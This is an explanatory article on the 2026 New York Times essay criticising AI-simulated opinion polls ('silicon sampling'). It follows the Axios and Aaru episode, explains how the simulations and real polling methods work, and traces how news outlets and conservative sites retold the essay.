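# Reactions to the April 2026 New York Times essay on AI-simulated opinion polls

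## The simulated poll in Axios and the essay it prompted

On 6 April 2026 The New York Times published a guest essay by Leif Weatherby and Benjamin Recht against silicon sampling. In silicon sampling, a researcher has a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) answer survey questions as many invented or modelled people, and uses the results in place of real people's answers. Weatherby directs the Digital Theory Lab at New York University, and Recht is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. Companies had been pitching such simulations to businesses and political campaigns since at least 2024. Weatherby and Recht were responding to a sentence about doctors and nurses on the news site Axios that turned out to be based on a simulation.

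News sites summarised and reprinted the essay, and a few conservative ones tied it to older complaints about polls that misjudged Donald Trump's support. Pollsters and the companies that sell simulated respondents argued over the practice. In much of that argument, they were responding to the Axios story and did not mention the essay, but their comments are easy to mistake for reactions to the essay.

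### The sentence in Axios

In its morning newsletter of 19 March 2026, Axios (2026) ran a short interview with Olivia Walton, who founded a maternal-health centre at Heartland Forward, a think tank in Bentonville, Arkansas. Walton was promoting a five-year campaign to reduce deaths in pregnancy and childbirth. The interview included a line on "new findings by Aaru", according to which a majority of people trust their own doctors and nurses. The newsletter gave no percentage and did not call the findings a poll. It also did not mention that Aaru is a New York start-up that makes its predictions by simulating people with AI.

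Axios also published the interview on its website, where editors later corrected it. The corrected version, Axios' *Olivia Walton*, credits the findings to "Aaru, an AI simulation research firm" and has a note at the foot about the addition. The note is undated, but Tangermann places the correction in March in *Foolish Pollsters Are Now Just Asking AI What Voters Would Say*, an April article for the technology site Futurism. A copy of the newsletter saved in August 2026 still had the original wording and no note.

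Axios's correction only added a description of the firm. The rest of the sentence is unchanged, so the findings still "show that a majority of people trust their own doctors and nurses". A reader who has never heard of an AI simulation research firm could easily suppose that it interviews people and then analyzes their answers in some way.

On the same day, Axios' *Thursday's health stories* (2026) placed the Walton interview directly above the results of a survey on weight-loss drugs that Axios runs with the polling company Ipsos. Axios gave the survey's sample size (1,225 adults), its dates, the panel Ipsos drew the adults from, and a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. It gave no such details for the Aaru line. One plausible reason is that the line contained no number, so it did not look like a poll result to the editor.

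### What Heartland Forward disclosed

Heartland Forward, which had commissioned the work, published the numbers that day. Its topline sheet, *Maternal Health Poll* (2026), which gives the overall results before any breakdown by group, reports that 52.6% trust physicians and 52.1% trust nurses. The sheet shows far larger majorities on other questions, with 88% of Americans viewing maternal mortality as a serious problem, 78.8% wanting more federal money spent on it, and 79.2% supporting paid maternity leave from employers.

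Heartland Forward partly disclosed the method. The last paragraph of its press release, *New National Research Finds Americans Ready to Act on Maternal Health* (2026), credits Aaru with a "large-scale simulation-based polling methodology surveying general-population adults". A copy saved on 19 March already contains that sentence, so Heartland Forward did not add it in response to critics. But the release never uses the term "AI", and "surveying general-population adults" is an odd way to describe a procedure with no human respondents.

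The topline sheet discloses more about how the poll was made and makes bolder claims for the result. A box about Aaru and the poll states that the company simulates "thousands of individuals built from real demographic and behavioral data", and claims that its approach, unlike traditional polling, avoids bias, tired respondents and the influence of interviewers. Aaru later defended its method more fully. The sheet omits nearly everything needed to check the poll: the wording of the questions, the AI model, the exact number of simulated people, the dates and any margin of error. Silver Bulletin, the newsletter of the election forecaster Nate Silver, called the sheet a methodology statement only in a loose sense, because it does not explain how the model works.

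Some smaller details are also unclear. In the sheet, support for the three main policies holds in "all 15 geographies tested". In the release, the fifteen are "audience segments" that Heartland Forward defines by geography, race, gender, insurance status and education. That list doesn't include party, yet the release describes a bipartisan groundswell and support across political lines. Perhaps Aaru gave its simulated people party loyalties and Heartland Forward left out the breakdown, but nothing Heartland Forward published confirms or rules this out.

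The figures on complications in pregnancy or childbirth are the ones that should have given people pause. According to the sheet, nearly 60% of respondents report that they or someone close to them has had such complications, as do 67.7% of rural respondents. In the release, the nearly 60% of respondents became "Nearly 60% of Americans". A language model can make a fair guess at whether a rural woman would support paid leave, but it has no personal experience of childbirth and no friends or family whose experience it could report. At best, the 60% is an estimate of how many real people would answer yes, but Heartland Forward presented it as what people had actually reported.

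The claim Axios printed was probably true. In *Most Americans lack confidence in health info from federal leaders*, O'Reilly (2026) reported for the American Medical Association that the vast majority of nearly 1,700 real adults polled in February 2026 trusted the public health information they got from their own primary care physicians. Aaru's figure of 52.6% looks low by comparison, but Aaru may have asked a different question, such as whom people would believe about maternal mortality. Without the wording, we can't tell whether the simulation was wrong. Axios therefore seems to have given readers a correct impression of how people regard their doctors, but a false impression of where the finding came from.

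Four months later, the same Heartland Forward project commissioned a poll of human respondents on maternal health from KAConsulting, the firm of the Republican pollster Kellyanne Conway. Axios' *Poll* (2026) also covered it, and this time included the method: 1,001 registered voters were interviewed between 12 and 16 July, with a margin of error of 3 points.

### How silicon sampling works

The basic procedure is simple enough to try at home. Silver Bulletin set it out in April, in an article that responds to the Axios story and does not mention the essay. It goes like this:

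1. The researcher writes a demographic profile, such as a white woman with a college degree who lives in Utah and earns $70,000 a year.
2. The profile goes into a prompt, the written instruction that a language model works from, with the direction to answer as this person would.
3. The researcher adds a survey question and, usually, a fixed list of permitted answers.
4. The model returns an answer. The researcher stores it and repeats the exercise a few thousand times with other profiles, in a mix that resembles the population.
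5. A tally of the stored answers gives a percentage, which looks just like the percentage from a poll.

Each simulated person is called a synthetic respondent. In 2025 the survey company Verasight tested the method using 1,500 American adults it had already interviewed. According to its *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, Verasight wrote a persona for each person based on race, age, education, party and other details, then sent each persona separately to several companies' models with a survey question. For a question on approval of Trump, it randomly listed the answers from strongly approve to strongly disapprove or the reverse, as pollsters do with human respondents to keep the order from biasing the result. Verasight could then compare the 1,500 simulated answers with the 1,500 real ones.

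People might expect simulated answers to match human ones because language models learn from an enormous quantity of human writing, which contains patterns linking who people are to what they tend to think. A research team led by Lisa Argyle tested the idea on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. When the team gave the model basic background on a person, the relations between ideas and attitudes in its answers mirrored those in answers from humans with the same background. The team called this property "algorithmic fidelity". *It's kind of like magic* (Key, 2026), a New Statesman article that quotes the Times essay, reports that when GPT-3 was asked for four words to describe Democrats or Republicans, it mostly complied but occasionally produced a long phrase, a small essay or nothing, much as people do.

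Commercial versions add information at several points. A model's training stops at some date, so its training data may not cover last month's news. Schneier on Security's *Using AI for Political Polling* (2024) proposed letting a simulated person look up the news and social media that people of that demographic would be seeing before it answers. Aaru does something close to this by feeding its agents the news they would be likely to consume. It also draws on both public and proprietary data, according to Daily Research News Online's *Further Funding for Consumer Simulation Platform Aaru* (2025).

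Electric Twin, a British competitor, uses data its clients already have. If a client has a large amount of data on 5,000 people, for example, the company tries to predict how those people would answer a new question. It makes several predictions for each synthetic respondent, using different models and prompts, and averages them. Another variant is the digital twin, a synthetic respondent modelled on one particular person. IPS Commons, a Singaporean policy site, describes a Stanford project that built more than 1,000 of these from in-depth interviews. Some firms mix real and synthetic respondents. In the same month as the Axios story, the Public Sentiment Institute published a poll of 373 real respondents and 114 AI agents, which made up nearly a quarter of the sample.

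All of these versions share one limit. FiftyPlusOne, a poll aggregator (a group that combines other organisations' polls into averages or forecasts), described it in *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026), written in late March in response to the Axios story and before the essay appeared. A company can generate 500 synthetic respondents or 50,000, but the larger number reveals nothing more about the public, because every answer is another draw from the same model. It is therefore rather strange that Heartland Forward's release mentions "targeted oversamples" in nine Southern states. In a human poll, an oversample means extra interviews with a group that would otherwise be too small to give a steady figure, and those interviews add information about the group. Simulating extra Mississippians only gives a more precise measure of what the model already produces for them.

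### Random samples, weighting and the margin of error

Readers can see what a silicon sample is missing only if they know what a human poll is supposed to contain and how far real polls now fall short of that.

An ideal poll uses a random sample, in which people are selected purely by chance and everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. If a pollster asks such a sample a yes-or-no question, the share who say yes will usually be close to the share in the whole population. The likely gap depends almost entirely on how many people answered and hardly at all on the size of the country. Recht (2026) remarks in *Polls Without People*, a post for a graduate course on forecasting, that this often feels miraculous.

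The margin of error measures how large that gap is likely to be. By convention, it is the distance from the true figure within which a random sample's result would fall about 95 times in 100 if chance were the only source of error. For a question on which opinion is about evenly split, the margin is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of respondents. The square root of 1,000 is about 32, and 1 divided by 32 is about 0.03, so 1,000 people give a margin of about 3 points either way. For the Axios-Ipsos survey, the square root of 1,225 is 35, which gives 2.9 points. To halve the margin, a pollster has to interview four times as many people.

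That arithmetic assumes that the people selected at random also answer, but most don't. Pew Research Center, one of the careful pollsters, surveys a standing panel of randomly selected Americans. Its *Methodology* (2026) reports that 3,488 of the 4,069 panellists approached for a June survey took part, but the response rate is 3% once Pew counts the people who ignored the original invitation to join the panel or later dropped out. Many pollsters have given up random selection and recruit volunteers to online panels, usually for money. The pollster Swasey points out in *Polling has become a playground for grifters, liars, and frauds* (2026) that these samples consist of people who sign up to take polls.

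Nonresponse bias occurs when the people who answer a poll think differently from those who don't. It skews the result in a way that the margin of error does not cover and that more interviews of the same sort will not correct.

Pollsters respond by weighting the sample, which means counting some respondents more and others less so that the sample matches the population on chosen traits. For example, half of a population might be women, while the sample has 400 women and 600 men. The pollster then counts each woman as 1.25 people and each man as about 0.83. If 60% of the women and 40% of the men said yes, the raw result is 48% and the weighted result is 50%. The two-point difference comes from the pollster's arithmetic, although every answer came from a person.

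The correction works only if the women who answered think like the women who did not, and likewise for the men. Pollsters cannot verify this from the poll itself, so they adjust for more traits in the hope of bringing the assumption closer to the truth. Pew weights its panel on a dozen variables, according to *All polls are models now* (Morris, 2026). Pollsters use judgement in choosing the traits and the statistical model, so two competent pollsters can get different results from the same interviews, as Nate Cohn of The New York Times showed in a 2016 experiment.

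A company could use the same formula to calculate a margin of error for a silicon sample, but it would describe how much the tally might shift if the company ran the same model again. There is no such formula for the more important gap between the model's output and public opinion, because the company did not randomly select anyone from the public.

### The argument of the essay

Weatherby and Recht argue that an opinion figure has value only "insofar as it summarizes the beliefs and opinions of actual humans", in a line Tangermann quotes. They concede that a simulated survey takes a small fraction of the money and time that a human one does, but they object that it achieves this by leaving out the real people's opinions that gave the number its meaning.

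The essay is more than a simple defence of tradition because it also explains why pollsters and social scientists find the idea tempting. Recht restated that explanation on his blog on 7 April, in *Unreal Is Here* (2026), which Theory of Computing Report carried. He writes that so few people respond to polls that pollsters already depend on simulation. Some use multilevel regression and poststratification, in which a statistical model estimates opinion in many small demographic groups and the pollster then combines the estimates, weighting each group by its size in the census. The result is the pollster's estimate of the percentage of the population who would say yes, based on the sample and some prior beliefs about the population, rather than the percentage of the sample who did. Interviews are the expensive part of this process, so someone who has come to trust the model will eventually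 ask why the interviews are still needed.

Recht thinks the press made that question easier to ask. If 520 of 1,000 respondents favour a candidate, the 52% can be read as a summary of what those people said, a measurement of what the country believes today, or a prediction of the vote in November. Journalists switch between these meanings, and Recht says election coverage has pushed polls towards prediction over the years. Someone who only wants a prediction has no particular need to talk to anyone, and other data may be more reliable than the answers of people who resent the call.

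Simulation adds a second source of error. Like a weighted poll, a silicon sample contains its maker's assumptions, but it also contains whatever leanings the language model picked up in training. A buyer cannot see these leanings from the tally. Key's article gives an example from a study led by Shibani Santurkar, which found that models refined with human feedback moved closer to the views of liberal, educated and wealthy Americans, and that every model represented some groups poorly, including Mormons and widows.

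Finally, Weatherby and Recht expect that once such figures circulate, they will damage an information system the two regard as already broken, and breed distrust. They also warn of numbers that "influence public opinion itself, rather than merely to report what the public thinks". A reader who learns that no people stood behind the Aaru line has less reason to believe the next percentage in Axios, even if it comes from 1,225 adults surveyed by Ipsos. Still, this is a forecast about how readers behave, and one corrected sentence does little to test it.

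The argument is strong against what Axios and Heartland Forward did. Both made claims about what people think or have lived through, and supporting such claims requires asking people. The argument is weaker against a buyer who only wants a forecast, such as which flavour of sparkling water will sell, and can check it against sales. Recht largely grants this. In *Frontiers in Making up People* (Recht, 2026), he wrote in October that language models are excellent at prediction and that the scholarly dispute is about measurement. He traces the difficulty to Walter Lippmann, the American journalist whose book *Public Opinion* came out in 1922, and says there is still no satisfactory answer to what it means to measure public opinion.

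A seller of simulations could also use part of the essay's argument against it. If published polls already depend partly on models, then the choice is between models, and the better one should win. Weatherby and Recht could reply that a weighted poll can still surprise the person who runs it, because the weights determine how much each answer counts but the answers come from outside the model. If rural women changed their minds last week, some of those in the sample will say so, whereas a simulation will reflect the change only if it has left some trace in the material the model was given. The strength of this reply depends on how heavily pollsters rely on their models, and the essay's own account of polling makes the reply harder to defend.

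In the post that Theory of Computing Report carried, Recht says that he and Weatherby consider the polling industry harmful to the public sphere. Unlike most critics of simulated polls, they are therefore not attacking silicon sampling to protect real polls.

The essay's urgency comes partly from the money going into simulated polling. Weatherby and Recht point out that Aaru and similar companies are raising hundreds of millions of dollars, and that established institutions, including Gallup and Stanford University, have begun to join in. Other reporting supports this. Aaru raised money in December 2025 at a headline valuation of $1 billion, while its annual recurring revenue was still under $10 million, according to Fortune (2026). Some investors bought in at a lower valuation, so the average was below $1 billion. Simile, another company that builds AI systems to predict human behaviour,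 raised $100 million in February 2026. The survey-software company Qualtrics announced in March that its clients could combine synthetic and human panels on one platform. Ipsos, which ran the human poll that shared a page with the Walton interview, is developing its own synthetic panels.

In the closing lines, which Tangermann quotes, Weatherby and Recht warn that "pure fictions" are close to passing for scientific and political knowledge, and that our understanding of society might become artificial as well. The Times has used more than one headline for the essay. The later one, which Recht gives in his October reading list, is "This Is What Will Ruin Public Opinion Polling for Good". The headline is slightly ambiguous, because "for good" can suggest that polling was sound until AI arrived or that it was already half ruined. Weatherby and Recht plainly hold the second view.

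## How general news outlets carried the essay

Singapore's The Straits Times (2026) reprinted the essay on 7 April, the day after it came out, under its original headline, *It's called 'silicon sampling' and it's going to ruin public opinion polling*. The reprint shows that an editor there thought the essay worth running, but not that anyone there had looked into the matter independently. An automated feed then copied the headline and opening lines onto the website of the DPEX Network, a data-protection community. A reader who came across the reprint and later saw the New York Times version under its newer headline could easily take them for two different articles.

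The retellings can be judged against the essay's opening lines, where Weatherby and Recht write that the findings Axios reported "were made up" and that no people were involved in creating the opinions. They also write that clicking through the links revealed the simulation, as did Axios's later note, so a reader could have found out where the Aaru line came from without waiting for a correction.

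### Futurism's summary

Of the general news outlets, only Futurism set out to explain the essay's argument. Tangermann named both authors, quoted them repeatedly and agreed with them. The article also cited two research papers, one by John Wihbey and Samantha D'Alonzo of Northeastern University and the other by Jamie Cummins, a psychologist at the University of Bern. The Cummins paper, which Recht put on a class reading list in October, is about how much a silicon sample depends on the researcher's choices in setting it up.

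The two papers give Futurism's article more support than a bare summary would have, but Tangermann quoted one of them selectively. The article says the Northeastern researchers, Wihbey and D’Alonzo, found that silicon samples are "generally not reliable substitutes for human respondents". Their paper, *AI simulations of audience attitudes and policy preferences*, is a review of other people's studies, mainly for communications staff who test messages on audiences. Tangermann also left out the first half of the sentence he quoted, where the researchers call language models "effective complements" for preliminary work such as refining a survey.

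The article also quotes their advice to use AI to improve research design while keeping human samples as the standard, so a careful reader would get the gist. But that advice fits awkwardly with the article's own verdict that making up responses with AI is "obviously a terrible alternative".

### The New Statesman's report

Key's article of 5 May was based on new reporting and made very little use of the essay. It opens with a phone call from Charlotte, an AI interviewer that the research company Prime Radiant built to question real people. In the fourth paragraph, Key quotes three words of the essay, "it's suddenly everywhere", and credits them to a Times op-ed without naming its writers. Key used the phrase as evidence that simulated respondents were past the experimental stage, and did not discuss the rest of the argument.

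The article quotes Fintan Smith, who worked for the pollster YouGov and the think tank Labour Together before co-founding a research start-up, Convergent Opinion. Smith thinks silicon sampling might do for a "fairly bog-standard market research tracker", meaning a survey that repeats the same questions at intervals, but could fail on anything novel. Smith's example is an election in which the party leaders dress up as chickens and run around Westminster hitting people. A language model has no similar event to draw on, so it has no good way to predict how voters would react.

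This is more practical for a buyer than a general warning, but it is harder to apply than it sounds. One reason to run a tracker is to catch the month in which opinion moves. If the buyer doesn't know beforehand which month that will be, a simulation that works only in ordinary months may fail when the buyer most needs it.

Some people building these tools had reservations too. James He, co-founder of Artificial Societies, which creates AI personas for market research, told Key that anyone who wants to be effective in a democracy should speak to real people. Jon Nash, co-founder of Prime Radiant, said there was very little interest in synthetic data in policy work because it still lacks credibility. His company is nevertheless working on synthetic respondents for a British mayoral election, which could help canvassers choose what to talk about on each street.

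The New Statesman's headline is more positive than the article. It reads "It's kind of like magic", followed by a line about why pollsters are replacing people with bots. Manoel Horta Ribeiro, an assistant professor at Princeton, spoke of magic when describing a survey that combines synthetic respondents with real ones, giving the researcher the benefit of a larger sample without, in theory, losing accuracy. Key concludes that silicon sampling on its own is unlikely to match human surveys. Most of the people Key interviewed insisted that research with humans would never go away.

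### Two commentaries that do not mention the essay

Two academic commentaries appeared at the end of May, within about a day of each other. Neither names Weatherby or Recht, though both could easily be read as replies to them.

*AI use needs a cautionary pause when it comes to public opinion*, a commentary by Shane Pereira and Elvin Xing, mentions Axios and Aaru. Pereira and Xing, researchers at Singapore's Institute of Policy Studies, published it with the broadcaster CNA on 28 May, and the institute carried it on IPS Commons under this title. They may well have read the New York Times essay, which The Straits Times had run in Singapore seven weeks earlier, but nothing in their commentary depends on it.

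Pereira and Xing are friendlier to the technology than Weatherby and Recht are. They think AI could help policymakers spot concerns early and get a quick first sense of how the public might react to a proposal, but they doubt it can replace conversation. Someone may support a policy and still worry about how the government will carry it out, and that worry often comes out only when an interviewer asks a follow-up question. They contrast simulation with Forward SG, a consultation that engaged more than 200,000 Singaporeans through surveys, roadshows and other channels.

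They also ask how it would feel to hear that a model had predicted your views but nobody had asked you for them. A citizen could accept that the prediction was right and still object to not being consulted. This objection is strongest against governments, which owe people a hearing in a way that a maker of sparkling water does not.

The other commentary, *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys*, is by Ambuj Tewari, a machine learning researcher at the University of Michigan. It appeared in The Conversation, a non-profit site that publishes articles by academics, and the University of Michigan Alumni Association (2026) posted a notice of it on 27 May. Tewari names neither the essay nor Axios, but his remark that pollsters may present synthetic results as if they came from surveys of people would fit the Axios episode fairly well.

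Tewari nonetheless comes closest to Recht's position. Tewari sees a survey as a tool for measuring what people think as well as for predicting what they will do. A thermometer takes your temperature directly, and you wouldn't trust one that displayed an AI model's estimate instead. Polls are a little less direct than this comparison suggests, since pollsters weight their results before publishing them.

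Tewari's better argument is that simulated survey answers may go unchecked. Engineers train self-driving cars partly on synthetic images of roads, which seems to work well enough, but a carmaker tests the car extensively on real roads before selling it and can retrain the system if the images have made it drive badly. A researcher who treats simulated answers as public opinion may have no such test, and may discover an error only after a government or business has acted on it. By the same reasoning, a company that kept comparing its simulations with new human surveys would meet much of the objection, but it would have to keep paying for those surveys, which Tewari notes can cost tens of thousands of dollars for 1,000 people and ten minutes of questions.

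Beyond the Singapore reprint and the British report, there is little sign that outlets abroad reprinted or covered the essay itself. No letters to the editor about it or coverage in other languages had been found by December 2026, though a thorough search of newspaper archives might still find some.

### What changed in the retelling

The outlets repeated the essay's simplest claims most consistently. Futurism, the New Statesman and the Singaporean commentary all reported that the Aaru figures came from a simulation and raised the question of public trust. Futurism also included the essay's point about cost and its closing warning about "pure fictions".

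Futurism's headline makes a sharper claim than the essay does, about "foolish pollsters" who ask AI what voters would say and publish the result at face value. But no pollster in the usual sense was involved in the Axios episode, and Aaru had simulated adults in general rather than voters. The essay is partly responsible, since its opening says that "polling companies" see an opportunity in the method. And some real pollsters do sell simulations. Key reports that in 2024 YouGov bought Yabble, a New Zealand company that pioneered synthetic responses, and that the British pollster Savanta recently launched a product named Virtual Personas. The headline is therefore an unfair description of the Axios episode, but a somewhat fairer one of where the industry is going.

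Tangermann also writes that Axios represented the findings as research based on the feedback of American adults. The newsletter did not say this, but left readers to assume it. The article also describes silicon sampling as "tricking" Axios, which suggests that someone hid the method. Heartland Forward's press release was evasive about AI, but it used the word "simulation", and the essay says that the links revealed the method, so carelessness explains the episode at least as well as trickery.

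Recht was not much more careful when writing informally. In the post that Theory of Computing Report carried on 7 April, Recht wrote that one of Aaru's "fake polls" had slipped into Axios "last week", but Axios had published the line on 19 March, almost three weeks earlier.

The most important change is that the coverage nearly drops the essay's point that pollsters already rely on simulation themselves. A little of it remains in Futurism, where Tangermann says that pollsters have long used statistical models to compensate for a relatively small pool of responses, but calls making up the responses wholesale a terrible alternative. The essay presents the older models as a step toward the new practice, while Futurism uses roughly the same facts to present them as a respectable method that the new practice threatens.

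Someone who knew the essay only from Futurism would probably think it defended ordinary polling, but Weatherby and Recht also criticise the polling industry. Breitbart and other conservative sites did connect the essay with discontent about existing polls, though their complaints differed from Weatherby and Recht's.

### How one essay comes to look like many reports

Pew Research Center's question-and-answer article *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling's future?* (2026) begins by observing that "recent news stories" may appear to spell doom for the polling industry. For the claim that companies are asking AI instead of people, it links to Futurism's article, the Times essay, and an article that Mother Jones published in March, before the essay came out. The Times piece is an opinion essay and Futurism's article is largely a summary of it, though a reader could reasonably take the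 three links to mean that three newsrooms had looked into the matter.

PulseAugur's *AI threatens future of public opinion polling* moved further from the original. The short summary, which the site credits to one of Google's smaller language models, says that polling's future is at risk and that "a Pew Research report indicates" as much. It appears to come from Pew's article, in which Courtney Kennedy, Pew's vice president of methods and innovation, was largely explaining why Pew's own surveys are safe. Kennedy warned that people would risk misunderstanding the public if they stopped polling and assumed that AI knew the answer. The summary dropped most of that condition and presented the worry with the authority of a research organisation.

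Several outlets republished Tewari's article, which The Conversation allows. The Conway Daily Sun, a local paper in New Hampshire, ran it, as did the website of AM 920 The Answer, an American talk radio station whose schedule includes a show hosted by Breitbart's editor-in-chief. News Arena India published a version on 30 June with a changed ending. Tewari had written "I'm confident" that further research could find sound ways to use AI without replacing people, but the Indian version attributed this view to experts in general, with the words "Experts say". The site does credit The Conversation at the end. The Singaporean commentary also appears in several places, including the listings of the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy, to which the Institute of Policy Studies belongs.

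The material appears in fifteen places, counting the original essay and every copy and summary mentioned here but not Mother Jones. Besides the Times, five of these places reprint, excerpt, name or link to the essay, and only Futurism discusses its argument at any length. The rest carry material that is independent of the essay, or copies of such material.

The independent pieces are useful because Key found out what British companies are building, and Tewari and the two Singaporean researchers made their own arguments. But none of these writers tested a simulation against real people for their articles, so their agreement that simulated opinion cannot replace real opinion is little evidence of how accurate the simulations are.

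## How Breitbart, ZeroHedge and Headline USA read it

Within two days the essay had reached readers who already distrusted polls. Breitbart, a populist conservative news site, covered it on 8 April 2026. ZeroHedge, a right-leaning blog about finance and politics, had published *No Real People Were Polled* by then. Both articles draw on the essay as well as the Axios story, although ZeroHedge credits "the NY Times" without naming Weatherby or Recht.

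No reliable source describes an article about the essay on Headline USA, a smaller conservative news site, or shows whether the site wrote its own or reprinted someone else's. The site therefore can't serve as evidence of how conservatives read the essay.

### Breitbart and Wynton Hall's claim

Breitbart summarised the essay closely, then added a claim from Wynton Hall, its social media director, that language models lean left because of their training data. His claim is more specific than the concerns about bias in the essay because it gives the error a political direction and a cause.

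People who write a great deal are not a cross-section of the country. If journalists write more than electricians do, the model will have learned about electricians partly from journalists, and when it simulates an electrician, its answers may reflect that. The size and direction of the bias depend on who wrote the text and how well the profile in the prompt corrects for it.

There is some evidence that simulated polls lean left. Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026) compared nine model set-ups with polls from the 2024 campaign and found that all of them overstated how favourably voters saw Kamala Harris. FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) notes that even the best model in Verasight's test overstated disapproval of Trump. The cause is less certain. In the Santurkar study, which the New Statesman cited, the shift towards liberal and wealthy opinion came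 with human feedback, after the models had learned from text. Someone could reasonably call that feedback training data too, but the remedy would then involve the people giving the feedback rather than the text. Some errors are also not partisan. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reported for Pew that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups.

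Even if Hall is right on both counts, Hall's complaint is different from the essay's. If a company knew its model leaned left by four points, it could satisfy Hall by subtracting them, but Weatherby and Recht would still object that it hadn't polled any people. In practice the lean probably varies by question, so the company would need human polls to measure it, and would then be doing much of what Weatherby and Recht want.

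### What ZeroHedge copied

Close to a third of the ZeroHedge article seems to be taken from the essay. A blog post, Awesome Capital's *No Real People Were Polled* (2026), reproduces the article in full, and three consecutive paragraphs on how pollsters adjust their results read like The New York Times. They use the newspaper's house style, "Mr. Cohn", for Nate Cohn, and include a disclosure that Siena College conducts polls for The Times, which a ZeroHedge writer would have little reason to add. The phrase about pollsters being able to "influence public opinion itself" also appears in Futurism's article, which attributes it to Weatherby and Recht.

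The copy does not mark these paragraphs as a quotation, but ZeroHedge may well have indented them, and a blog can easily lose that formatting when it pastes in an article. It would therefore be unfair to accuse ZeroHedge of passing the words off as its own.

The first of the three paragraphs describes a pollster whose sample is 80% Republican and 20% Democratic. The pollster thinks the country is closer to an even split and rebalances the results to fit, so the percentage that readers see is the output of a model. The other two paragraphs describe Cohn's experiment, in which five pollsters worked from the same data and got results that spanned five points.

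ZeroHedge presumably kept this part of the essay because it suited an audience that thinks badly of pollsters. Its readers got a fuller account of Weatherby and Recht's views on this point than Futurism's readers did.

In this passage, Weatherby and Recht were warning about the models that ordinary pollsters use, before turning to the dangers of simulation. They found it alarming that a pollster could use such a model to nudge a poll "in a certain direction". Conservative critics had been saying something fairly close to that for years, and ZeroHedge did not have to distort the warning.

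### What ZeroHedge added

Just before the borrowed passage, ZeroHedge says the point of polling is to capture what people actually think, and adds in brackets that this comes after "oversampling your preferred party" to make it look as if people like Hillary Clinton. The joke fits poorly with the essay's example, in which the sample has too many Republicans and the pollster's correction helps the Democrats' side of the question. Weighting would correct a sample with too many Democrats in the same way.

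The joke implies a better complaint, which is that the pollster may be correcting the sample to the wrong target. The pollster has to rebalance the sample to some target, which the essay calls a "perceived reality". If the pollster believes the parties are level when Republicans are four points ahead, the correction will introduce an error, however many people of either party answered. A critic who suspects pollsters of favouring Democrats should therefore look at the target rather than the raw sample.

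A shift in the meaning of "model" contributes to the partisan reading. When the essay says that every model has "its own biases", it means a pollster's statistical method, whose biases come from choices such as whether to adjust for education. Two paragraphs later, ZeroHedge writes about models "tuned by the biases of their creators". Here "models" means language models, and "biases" seems to mean political opinions. Someone reading quickly would take the two passages for one argument about biased machines.

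ZeroHedge also used harsher language than the essay. It called the findings in Axios "completely fabricated" and silicon sampling in general "outright fabrication". Big Muddy Blog's *What is a public opinion poll without the public* (2026), a personal blog post that agreed with the essay, simply repeated its words "were made up". The blogger also worried about bias, writing that the shortcut magnifies it, but directed readers to a series of posts on language models in social science rather than turning to Trump. "Made up" is harsh too, but it can simply mean that no people were involved. "Fabrication" suggests fraud, and Heartland Forward had disclosed the simulation, though not plainly.

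The site goes further, saying without an example that companies prompt their models to produce whatever opinions the client wants to see. Outsiders can't rule out that Heartland Forward's questions were leading without seeing their wording, but the same would be true of a human poll whose sponsor withheld the questions. A summary of the article on the note-taking site The Note then introduced an error by saying that Axios had retracted the information, when Axios had only added a description of Aaru.

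The article also cites Walter Lippmann as warning that democracy depends on an accurate picture of what the public wants. This is nearly the opposite of his argument in *Public Opinion*, which is mostly about how poorly the public understands the world and how little it can therefore be expected to direct a government. ZeroHedge then praises traditional polling because it "at least began with real responses from real citizens", a few paragraphs after mocking it as rigged. A person can hold both views, since a rigged poll may still have started with real answers, but the article doesn't reconcile them.

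Finally, under the subheading "Fake Polling Also Picked Kamala Harris", it adds that Aaru's simulation on the eve of the 2024 election projected a narrow Harris win.

### A suspicion older than the essay

In April 2025, a year before the essay, Trump phoned in to a television programme and the co-host Bill O'Reilly asked whether bad polls hurt his feelings. Trump replied that they were "fake polls", according to The Washington Times (2025). Surveys by The New York Times and by The Washington Post with ABC News and Ipsos had his approval slipping at the time. Those pollsters had interviewed people, but when Recht calls Aaru's work fake, or Silver Bulletin heads an article "AI polls are fake polls", the word means that nobody was interviewed. Someone who had believed Trump in 2025 could easily read the second charge as confirmation of the first. The two charges were still being mixed in October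 2026, when Faria (2026), in *The polling industry keeps falling for (and promoting) fake polls*, told readers of the conservative Washington Examiner that the industry accepts fake polls when they fit the narrative of a race.

Some conservatives had made the older charge in detail. The Daily Signal's *How Pollsters Rig the Numbers Against Trump*, from May 2025, repeats a complaint by Larry Kudlow, a broadcaster and former economic adviser to Trump. Kudlow had found that about a third of the respondents in the Times and Post polls said they had voted for Trump in 2024. The Daily Signal's commentator thought the share should have been half and concluded that the pollsters were leaving Trump voters out on purpose.

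This complaint is mostly a mistake about who was in the sample. About 77 million people voted for Trump in 2024. That was half of those who voted, but a little under a third of the more than 260 million adults in the United States, so a survey of adults in which half had voted for Trump would have had far too many Trump voters. The complaint is slightly stronger against a poll of registered voters, such as the Times poll, where the share should be nearer 40%. Half would still be too high, because many registered voters don't vote.

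The Spectator Australia argued, more convincingly, that the pollsters with the worst approval figures for Trump had also done worst in 2024. ABC, the Post and Ipsos, for example, put Trump's approval at 39%. Their last poll before the election had Harris three points ahead, and Trump won the popular vote by one and a half. That is a good reason to mistrust the 39%, though not to throw it out. The poll missed the gap between the candidates by four and a half points, which is a little over two points on each if the error was split evenly. Adding that back would give Trump about 41%, which is still a poor rating.

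### How much the suspicion proves

Someone who doesn't believe the talk of rigging could still have some reason to trust polls less after reading the essay. Polls underestimated Trump in three consecutive presidential elections, according to the AFP report *US pollsters underestimate Trump support* (2024), and in 2024 they did so by 0.9 to 2.7 points in the seven swing states, according to The Fulcrum (2024). Most readers never see the choices pollsters make, and two academics were now saying in The New York Times, which publishes its own polls, that these choices can move a result by more than the margin of error. A silicon sample adds a language model whose leanings may be unknown even to the company selling it. If human polls have been wrong in one direction and nobody has fully fixed them, it seems rash to expect better from a less visible method trained on text that may lean the same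 way.

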